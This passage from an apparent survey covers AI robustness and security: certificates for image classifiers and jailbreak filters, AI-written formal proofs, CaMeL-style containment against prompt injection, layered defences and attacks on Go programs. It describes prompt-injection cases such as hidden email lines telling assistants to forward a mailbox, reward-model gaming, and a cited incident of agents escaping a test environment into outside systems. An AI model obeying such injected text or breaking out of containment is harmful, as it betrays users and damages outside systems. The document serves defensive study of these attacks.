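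Smoothing extends to larger pictures and networks. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test photographs against changes of length 0.5. This is a small change when spread over a photograph with 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about a third of one step on the 256-step colour scale.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools that bound a network's outputs, using shared problems and prescribed computers. The tool α,β-CROWN won each year from 2021 to 2024. It combines bounds from convex relaxation with splitting into cases. Its developers say it can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters, but even small language models have billions. Cullen and colleagues point out that the competition leaves out smoothing, so users can't use it to compare smoothing with bounding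 methods.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate for text needs a different set of allowed changes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed such a certificate in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, protects a filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless. It assumes that the attacker appends tokens to a harmful request, up to a fixed limit, say 20. The system checks the full prompt, then erases the last token and checks again, and so on until it has erased 20. If the filter flags any of the 21 versions, the system blocks the prompt.

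One of those versions is the original request without the addition, so the filter will catch the attacked prompt whenever it would have caught the original, no matter what the attacker added. If it catches 92% of plain harmful requests, it catches at least 92% of these attacks.

The guarantee takes much more computation if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a prompt of 50 tokens with up to three additions in unknown places, the system has to check 20,876 versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it.

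*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer all of them. A vote then decides whether the prompt is a jailbreak, and the user gets an answer that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy independently has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least five of nine do so is about 2%.

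But if the chance per copy is 80%, the vote raises it to 98%. The certificate applies only in the first situation, so it depends on the assumption that an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. This is plausible for the strings of odd symbols that automatic searches produce, but less so for a persuasive story in plain English, which still makes sense with a few typing errors.

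### What a certificate leaves open

Certificates for images and text depend on the attacker keeping any changes within a limit, and the person who receives an input usually cannot tell whether the attacker did. Cullen and colleagues base their main objection on this. A certificate's radius measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have such a radius too.

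Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog by a distance of 2, and the system answers "cat" with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate is valid even though the answer is wrong. At the extreme, a classifier that answers "cat" with probability 0.75 for every input will get a certificate each time. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not in itself show whether someone has tampered with the input.

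The certificate does still rule out that a change smaller than 1.16 caused the wrong answer. If the attacker had moved the dog picture by less than that, the original would lie within the certified radius, and the system would also have answered "cat" for it. A certificate therefore gives protection where something outside the model limits the attacker, but for a picture from an unknown sender there may be no such limit.

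A certificate for small changes to pixel values is also unlikely to cover changes such as a slight rotation, which can alter many values by a large amount while a person sees the same picture. Publishing the certified radii can help attackers, because it shows them which small changes they can skip in their search. Cullen and colleagues worry most about buyers who hear the word "guarantee" and drop other protections. They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think the way researchers present certificates is likely to create a false sense of security.

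### Harm, and models of the world

Even a perfect verifier would need a specification to check a chatbot against. A specification that forbids harmful advice has to define "harmful", and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the word is vague and that people disagree about some cases. Whether advice does harm also depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

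They reply that many uses don't require a general definition. Engineers routinely write specifications that require a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay inside a safe region. A specification for a system that designs medicines could limit how toxic its molecules may be. For broader concepts, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest simpler stand-ins, or a logical formula in which a neural network supplies the meaning of a word such as "injury".

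That last option brings back the original problem. If a network decides what counts as an injury, an attacker can look for situations that it misjudges, and the proof will still hold in those situations even when someone gets hurt. The guarantee would be only as good as that network's robustness, which developers would have to improve by the usual methods.

The world model raises a similar difficulty. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on today's physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They concede that physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends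 on facts about human cells.

They also propose to include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof over $n$ steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

If the chance of error per step, $\epsilon$, is one in a million, the chance of no error over 1,000 steps is at least 99.9%, but it falls to 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand. A long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate model. The value of $\epsilon$ would most likely have to come from tests and expert judgment.

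Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing everything that people might do, without probabilities, and proving safety for each possibility. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but it can make a system too cautious to be useful. For example, a driverless car could hardly drive past pedestrians on a pavement if it had to be safe whatever they did.

They offer two broader replies. The first is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and stating them in a world model at least lets others check them. This is a good argument for making models explicit, but an explicit model can still be inaccurate. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But a plan only requires the model to be accurate about one course of events,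 which isn't enough for a guarantee that has to cover all of them.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet write the proofs their approach requires, but predicted that it soon would. That forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year project in 2024 to formalise the same theorem.

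The same ability now applies to software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

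Anthropic and Theorem started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked each step. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines.

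Trying to prove a program safe also reveals its bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says such attempts found several hundred bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs.

The proofs cover only programs that run as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faults in real hardware, or show that the libraries compute the right results. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. For cryptographic code, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline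 with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a process that translates production programs into the proof language Lean and has AI systems complete the correctness proofs.

As proofs become easier to produce, the work shifts to the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that nobody needs to read a proof that a computer has checked, but somebody has to read the definitions and the model of the machine, because a mistake there can make the proof worthless. When verification took years, experts examined each result closely, and bugs still turned up in celebrated systems such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

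A proof of this kind can show that an AI agent cannot break out of its container through a memory error, but not that the agent will pay the right supplier. That depends on a neural network's judgment, and none of these projects proves anything about neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expected something close to this, with AI writing proofs about ordinary programs.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also funded this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme first led by Dalrymple. One part was to build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and another was to fund machine-learning research that would make the approach work. ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had done so because frontier models were improving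 so fast that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without its help.

The programme has since changed its leadership and its targets. Ammann writes as its new director in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of its thesis. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. The projects' subjects range from the code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents.

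## The case for designing around a fallible model

No proof yet guarantees the judgment of a large neural network, and every method of improving one has left some attacks that still work. A developer can accept this and limit the damage a failure can do. Suppose a fraudster sends false invoices to a company's payment assistant. If the company's bank lets the assistant pay out at most €1,000 a day, the fraudster can take no more than that in a day, however many invoices arrive and however convincing they are.

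Security engineers have long designed operating systems to treat every running program as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, proposes treating the model inside an AI agent the same way and enforcing security outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to an office worker who may fall for a phishing email. The worker's computer should stay secure when that happens, and the software around a model should stay secure when the model makes a similar mistake.

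### When one model trains another

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made a broader version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They had trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They personally estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. "Solving" it meant only that attackers could no longer cause a catastrophe in practice.

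FAR.AI distinguishes a *main system*, which acts in the world, from a *helper*, which developers use to train or check the main system. A common helper is a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings to score answers. Training then adjusts the main system to produce answers that score higher.

An error in the reward model can affect every conversation, because training steers the main system towards answers the reward model scores highly, whereas a customer who tricks the main system affects one conversation. Suppose the reward model gives an honest "I don't know" 6 out of 10 and a confident false answer 8. Training will make the false answer more likely for all customers, even without an attacker. Real reward models give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main system close to its earlier behaviour.

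FAR.AI therefore rates the risk as high where the main system learns from a helper's scores, and as low to medium where the main system imitates human examples or where a helper only inspects it. Imitation, however, limits the main system to roughly human performance.

FAR.AI's preferred remedy is *fault-tolerant alignment*, meaning training and checking methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable. If a helper only tests the main system, developers can stop the main system from querying it and keep the test results out of training. They can't do this with a helper that supplies the training scores. Instead, they could periodically restore an earlier version of the main system and retrain it with the current, corrected helper. This approach would tolerate a trick that fools the helper once, as long as the same trick did not work again. Some component must still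 be trustworthy, but FAR.AI expects a small core to be easier to secure than a large model.

### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind for defending against prompt injection. In an ordinary agent, the user's request and the contents of emails and web pages reach the model as one stream of text. CaMeL keeps them apart by using two models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and makes the plan, but never receives emails or web pages. The *quarantined* model reads those, but cannot use tools.

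Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
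2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address counts as untrusted too.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. In this example, it may send without asking only if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses. Otherwise it asks the user.

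Suppose someone has hidden a line in the email telling AI assistants to forward the whole mailbox. The line may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program has no such step. A subtler line might give the attacker's address as Bob's new one. If the quarantined model returned that address, Willison's original design would send the reminder there. CaMeL's interpreter finds that the address is not on the list and asks the user.

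The attack still works if the user approves without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people must write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may start to accept them all.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, as nearly complete protection with comparable task performance. Later tests also found strong protection, but with a much larger drop in task performance.

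*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the benchmark's 16 banking tasks three times each on two models, with and without the policy checks.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
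| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |

*CapLite* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. All three sources present rival systems, so their authors had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. SecureClaw, one of these rivals, completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

The banking results suggest that the split between two models stops most of these attacks by itself, and that the policies cause much of the lost usefulness. About two thirds of the attacks needed an action that would never be in the plan for the user's task. The policies deal with the rest, but they also block legitimate tasks such as paying a bill from a file, because the payment details come from an untrusted source.

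Planning without seeing the data also makes agents less able to complete tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers something unexpected. The smaller loss for the strongest models suggests that better planners can anticipate more of what they will need.

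### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly, text the agent reads can't add an action to the plan. This holds for any wording, so it is a guarantee in the same sense as a certificate for an image classifier. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model being robust.

Untrusted text can still influence which planned branch the program takes and what data it passes on, unless a policy forbids it. If the user wants a summary of a web page, a lie on the page can end up in the summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of CaMeL's gaps, along with its trust in the initial request. If a user tells the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies, whoever wrote the file decides the payment. Garby and colleagues regard that case as a limit of any defence that tracks only where data came from.

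The interpreter can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a value as secret when the program changes it because of secret information, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. Suppose a flag starts as true, and the program sets it to false if a bank balance is below €10,000. A flag that stays true shows that the balance is at least €10,000, but CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, so the program may send it to anyone.

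They therefore designed a small programming language, LLMbda, with machine-checked proofs that its tags catch such flows. A banking agent written in it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and, with GPT-5.2, completed 75% of the ordinary tasks. Reaching 75% required letting the planner declare exceptions in advance for certain untrusted data, and both successful attacks used one. The proofs cover only the software around the model.

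CaMeL's guarantee also fails when one protected agent calls another. The first agent may copy text from a web page into its message, and the second will treat the whole message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged across models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the separate channels. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none did against GPT-5.5, so these attacks are too weak to measure what CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

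Other researchers have extended what CaMeL can check and where it can work. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket that you open". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan against such rules before the plan runs. It allows for a loop repeating any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

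Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan has to allow for whatever the screen might show, so it averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, the protected agent solved 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. Attackers could not add actions, but they could steer the agent down a branch it had already planned. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

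### The arithmetic of layers

Developers can combine several safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them, as Kim and colleagues (2026) recommend in their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. Suppose a filter checks incoming text, the model has had training against injections, and a monitor reviews each action. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

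$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If the same attacks beat every layer, the share is 10%, and two of the layers add nothing.

Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 5% of attacks beat all three layers because all three rely on similar language models, and misses among the other 95% are independent. Each layer must then miss about 5.3% of those others to reach 10% overall. The share that gets past all three is

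$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

FAR.AI gives two reasons to expect stacked models to fail on the same inputs. Attacks on one model often work on others, and an attacker can combine attacks on several models in one input. In tests, such stacks have generally stopped most ready-made attacks but done much worse against attacks designed for the whole stack. Layers of different kinds should share fewer weaknesses. For example, a daily payment limit doesn't depend on interpreting text, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording an input.

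### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

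He advises relying on safeguards that contain no language model. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to use tools that the stranger couldn't. Operators should log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system.

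In August 2026 the NCSC followed this with interim guidance on agents, which called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely on safety features built into the model.

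In the United States, NIST (2026) has endorsed a move to continuous monitoring and updating, citing a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI. An operator who works this way expects new attacks after release and keeps correcting the system, instead of treating approval before release as final.

### Where containment falls short

Safeguards outside the model can fail too. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output had changed the limits of its sandbox, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment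 through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper presents the incident as a reason for better containment, but the incident also shows that a single gap in containment can expose outside systems.

A more basic objection is that these designs control only actions, and a model can cause harm without taking any. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the explanation itself is dangerous, and there is no tool call for an interpreter to block. Open-ended tasks are also a problem, because an assistant told to "deal with my inbox" has to read the emails before it can know what to do, and CaMeL's planner is not allowed to read them. Fixed rules are also a poor substitute for judgment. Sending a salary list to an accountant may be routine one week and a serious breach the next, if she has left the firm. *Rethinking Agent Security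 as a Networking Problem* (2026) concedes that whether an action is appropriate often depends on context that fixed rules cannot express, and proposes adding policies that take context into account.

Defenders of containment can reply that much paid work is bounded and open-ended work often contains bounded parts. For example, an assistant could read an inbox freely and draft replies, while a person approves anything that leaves the company. This keeps the harm small as long as the person reads what they approve.

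The reply is weaker when the danger lies in the text a chatbot writes. A developer can restrict who may use the chatbot, or add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. But telling a dangerous explanation from a harmless chemistry lesson takes judgment, so the filter will usually be another model. An attacker can then search for dangerous answers that the filter lets through.

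## Does better generalisation protect against attackers?

The evidence suggests that better generalisation protects models against attackers only to a limited extent. Attackers who search for weak points still defeat models that perform extremely well on average. Work that helps a hospital's tumour detector handle slides from other hospitals may therefore do little to stop criminals from fooling a bank's fraud detector.

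### How developers improve generalisation

Models often fail on unfamiliar inputs because they have learned a shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier learns to label green landscapes "cow", so it misclassifies a cow on a beach.

The most direct remedy is more varied training data. Developers usually *pretrain* a model on a large and varied collection, which will include some cows on beaches, before training it for the task. *Data augmentation* adds variety by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring the training pictures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. If random recolouring turns many pastures brown, green no longer predicts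 "cow". Augmentation helps only if the developer happens to choose changes that cancel the shortcut.

Two other methods change what training minimises. *Distributionally robust optimisation* prepares the model for the worst of several possible input distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions that the developer wants to cover. The $\max$ here picks one distribution for all the pictures, whereas in adversarial training it picks the worst change to each picture.

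*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the training data into groups, such as water birds against land backgrounds, and lets $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. If a model gets 1% of one group wrong and 40% of another, its error rate on any mixture of the two is at most 40%. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss at the time.

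Of the 4,795 training pictures of birds, only 56 showed water birds on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The new objective raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but on a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was only 41.1%. A large network can memorise its whole training set, which brings its training loss close to zero for every group. Stopping the training early prevented this. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0% on birds and 88.3% on hair colour, while average accuracy fell by three or four points. The method requires a group label for every training example.

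*Invariant risk minimisation* uses data from several environments, such as countries, and tries to keep only the relationships that are the same in all of them. Let $\phi$ turn a picture into a representation, let $w$ be a classifier that works on that representation, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w}\circ\phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

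The condition requires a single $w$ to be the best possible classifier for that representation in every environment at once.

Suppose cows have the label +1 and camels −1. A background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it agrees with the label in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another. If a model uses only this feature and is trained with squared error, the best weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first country and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. A shape feature that agrees with the label in 95% of pictures from each country has a best weight of 0.9 in both. The condition therefore allows shape and excludes background. Ordinary training would use both features, because the background adds some information in each country.

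Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{e} R^e(\phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2$$

In this version $\phi$ produces the prediction itself, $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient measures how fast the loss in an environment changes as one rescales the predictions. A predictor equal to 0.7 times the background feature has a gradient of +0.14 in the first country and −0.14 in the second, so it incurs a penalty. A predictor equal to 0.9 times the shape feature has a gradient of zero in both countries.

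A small penalty doesn't ensure that the model has dropped the shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a predictor can use the stable features on nearly all training inputs, behave like an ordinary model on the rest, and still have a very small penalty. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, the predictor behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all inputs.

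### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for such methods, and trained 45,900 networks on it. Each of its seven image collections contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. They also compared ways of choosing each method's settings. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain.

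| Method | Settings chosen on the training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Best of the nine methods | 67.2% | 69.4% |

When the researchers gave ordinary training a large network, augmentation and careful tuning, no special method beat it by more than a point. The right-hand column is unrealistic, because a developer rarely has labelled data from the place where a model will be used. On digits with misleading colours, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training when the researchers chose the settings on the test domain, but 51.8% against 52.0% when they chose the settings on the training domains. The method can therefore remove a shortcut, but a developer may be unable to tell which settings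 do so.

The result is consistent with the large gains Sagawa and colleagues reported, because their rare groups appeared in the training data, with labels, whereas DomainBed tests on domains the model has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

Ordinary progress does carry over to many unplanned shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. After a change of scale, the results for many shifts lay close to a straight line:

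$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

As before, $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models for a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has about 78% on shifted data, and one with 99% has about 97%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining sometimes did the same, but on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the pretrained models followed a different line.

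The tumour slides are an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse after the shift. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model with the best test score will do best on its own slides.

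Most of this evidence comes from older image classifiers, but the problem remains. *Science of Safe AI* noted in 2025 that robust training still focuses on artificial changes to pixels, whereas outdoor cameras face rain and fog. It added that every new patient may differ from those in a medical model's training data. In language models, refusals of questions asked alone have sometimes failed to carry over to questions that come with documents.

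### Why searching changes the odds

Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary inputs. A developer who tests it on 100,000 random inputs will see at least one failure with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. In nine out of ten such tests, the model gets a perfect score.

An attacker can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. Suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no features, all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations are equally likely, and the model fails on just one of them. The model then fails on about one random input in a million. Suppose also that the model outputs a confidence score, which drops a little with each feature that matches the failing combination. The attacker can take any input, flip one feature at a time, and keep each flip that lowers the score. After at most 20 flips, every feature matches and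 the model fails.

Better generalisation hardly slows this attacker down. If the model failed only when 23 features matched, ordinary failures would be eight times rarer, but the attacker would need only three more flips. Searching a real model can take far more effort, because progress is rarely this smooth. It can still be practical, as researchers found when they attacked programs that play the board game Go.

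### Superhuman Go programs

Go should favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. The programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they train against a strong opponent from the start.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack that FAR.AI cited in its case for fault tolerance. The target was KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. The researchers could feed any position to its network and read the output, but they couldn't see its parameters. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every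 game against the full program, so training began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. A new adversary, trained against the patched program, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, and was often corrected only one move before the capture.

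KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Finding it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An expert player on the team then learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

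### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training the program against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old design might evaluate groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings.

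The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But new adversaries still won many games against all three defences.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | A trick that doesn't use rings | 512 | 91% |
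| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the program examined 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the study, reports that another ring attack against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536. But the attackers still used much less compute than the defenders. The last adversary in the series used 26% as much as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

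Most of the successful attacks were variations on one idea. KataGo's developer pointed this out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, noting that the attack on the vision transformer still used a ring. A person who has learned to watch for rings can handle a larger or longer one just as easily. The programs coped with almost any position that arises in normal play, but they failed to generalise from some rings to others. Developers who want generalisation to protect a model therefore have to improve it for the kinds of input that attackers will produce, and average scores on ordinary inputs barely measure that.

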